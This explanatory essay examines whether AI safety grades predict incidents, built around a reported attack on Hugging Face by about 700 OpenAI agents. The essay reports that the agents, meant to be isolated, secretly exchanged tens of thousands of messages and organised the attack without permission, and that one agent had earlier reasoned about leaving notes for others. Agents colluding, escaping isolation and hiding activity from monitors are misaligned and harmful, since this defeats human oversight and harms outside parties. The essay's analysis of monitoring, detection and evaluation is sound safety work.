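The victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI then disclosed its role within about a day, so the delay was mainly in detection. If the agents had done something outsiders were unlikely to notice, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

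Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then investigated, working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. The researchers state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore put more weight on this report than on METR's November study of Anthropic, for which the company withheld most of the best evidence.

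They found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The programmer Simon Willison called the size of the group the report's biggest revelation, and noted that OpenAI's own report mostly repeated what the company had already said in a conference talk. A list of AI incidents compiled from company statements in July would have lacked the group's size, a basic measure of how serious this incident was.

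The investigation focused on how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. An inquiry into OpenAI's assurance would instead examine who decided which runs to monitor and whether anyone independent of that person reviewed the decision. It would also examine whether anybody had tested the isolation by checking if one agent could pass a message to another, and whether the board knew that some runs were unmonitored.

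There may have been an earlier warning. According to *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026), about two months before the attack an agent reasoned that it might reach other agents by leaving a note, though it thought this would probably not work. The importance of such a message is much easier to recognise afterwards, but an internal auditor who sampled agents' reasoning from unmonitored runs might have found this one or something like it.

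### Comparing the attack with the published grades

The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack, and ranked OpenAI second of nine companies. Because the evidence was collected before the attack, the ranking can be used to test predictive validity, but the result provides almost no evidence of whether higher grades go with fewer failures. If such an attack were equally likely to come from any of the nine, it would come from one of the top two 22% of the time.

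Guidelight's grades cannot serve as a prediction at all, because they came out after the attack and partly reflected OpenAI's response to it.

METR's warning about rogue deployments looks more credible now, because agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, organised themselves without permission a few months later. But METR deliberately avoided comparing the companies, so there is no ranking of OpenAI's controls to check against the incident.

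Even with more cases, comparing grades with breaches could be misleading. Suppose that the four companies at the top of the index each disclosed a breach by their agents, and the other five disclosed none. If the four companies with breaches were a random draw from the nine, this pattern would have a 1 in 126 chance, so a careless analyst could conclude that high safety grades go with more breaches. A better explanation would be that the leading companies run more capable agents, run more of them, and disclose more of what goes wrong.

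Larkfield and Westmere, the two invented developers, show how far disclosed incidents can mislead:

| In one year | Larkfield | Westmere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 200,000 | 3 million |
| Serious incidents that happened | 2 | 6 |
| Serious incidents that the company found and disclosed | 1 | 6 |
| Disclosed incidents per million sessions | 5 | 2 |
| Actual incidents per million sessions | 10 | 2 |

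Larkfield's agents cause incidents five times as often as Westmere's, yet a journalist who counts disclosures will report that Westmere had six times as many incidents. Dividing by the number of sessions corrects most of the error, but developers seldom publish that number, and Larkfield's rate would still be too low because it leaves out the incident Larkfield missed.

Even with perfect records, chance could hide a real difference between highly and poorly graded developers. Suppose six highly graded developers each have a serious incident once every four years on average, and six poorly graded ones each have one every two years. The grades would be very informative, but in any single year there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance that the highly graded group had at least as many incidents as the other.

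So the Hugging Face attack neither refutes OpenAI's grades nor supports those of its competitors. It does show that anyone who predicted in June that OpenAI would quickly notice an attack by its own agents would have been wrong.

### The records that a real test would need

A regulator or an industry body would have to collect most of the data, because a company has little reason to report incidents that its competitors keep quiet. It would need, for every developer:

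- **Dated grades** on the same scale, with the score for each component and the level of assurance behind it.
- **Every incident**, including near misses, under definitions that somebody fixed before the counting began. Developers with no incidents should have to say so.
- **Exposure**, such as agent sessions, with a note of how capable the agents were and what they had permission to do.
- **Detection rates**, from tests in which outsiders plant unauthorised actions and count how many the company notices.
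- **Withdrawals**. A developer that stops taking part should stay in the data with its last grade, so that it cannot erase an accident by letting its rating lapse.

Detection rates allow a rough correction for incidents that nobody found. Westmere's monitor caught 85% of the actions that its assessors planted, so if it also caught 17 real ones, the true number was probably about 20. This assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to detect as planted misbehaviour. If agents learn to hide what they do, the estimate will be too low.

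Even with all these records, a study of the twelve developers above would need about 68 serious incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting that the higher-rated group has half the incident rate of the other, at the usual 5% significance level. At 4.5 incidents a year, collecting that many would take about 15 years. By then the models and controls would be very different, and the scale probably would be too.

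Counting near misses could shorten the wait for data. If they were 20 times as common as serious incidents and followed the same pattern, nine months of data would be enough. But minor events alone can be misleading. In South Africa's mines, reported injuries fell for years while the death rate did not change. Researchers would have to check periodically that near misses and serious incidents still rise and fall together.

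Developers could test single components much sooner. Suppose Larkfield has 40 teams that use agents, but too few auditors to retest every team's fixes. It could choose 20 teams at random and have the auditors retest their fixes before anyone closes a finding, while the other 20 keep the old rules. After six months, an outside assessor who did not know which group each team was in would look for old faults in all 40. Random selection would deal with most confounders, and faults are common enough to count. The result would show whether one of the practices that the scale rewards keeps faults from coming back, but not whether level 4 developers have fewer disasters.
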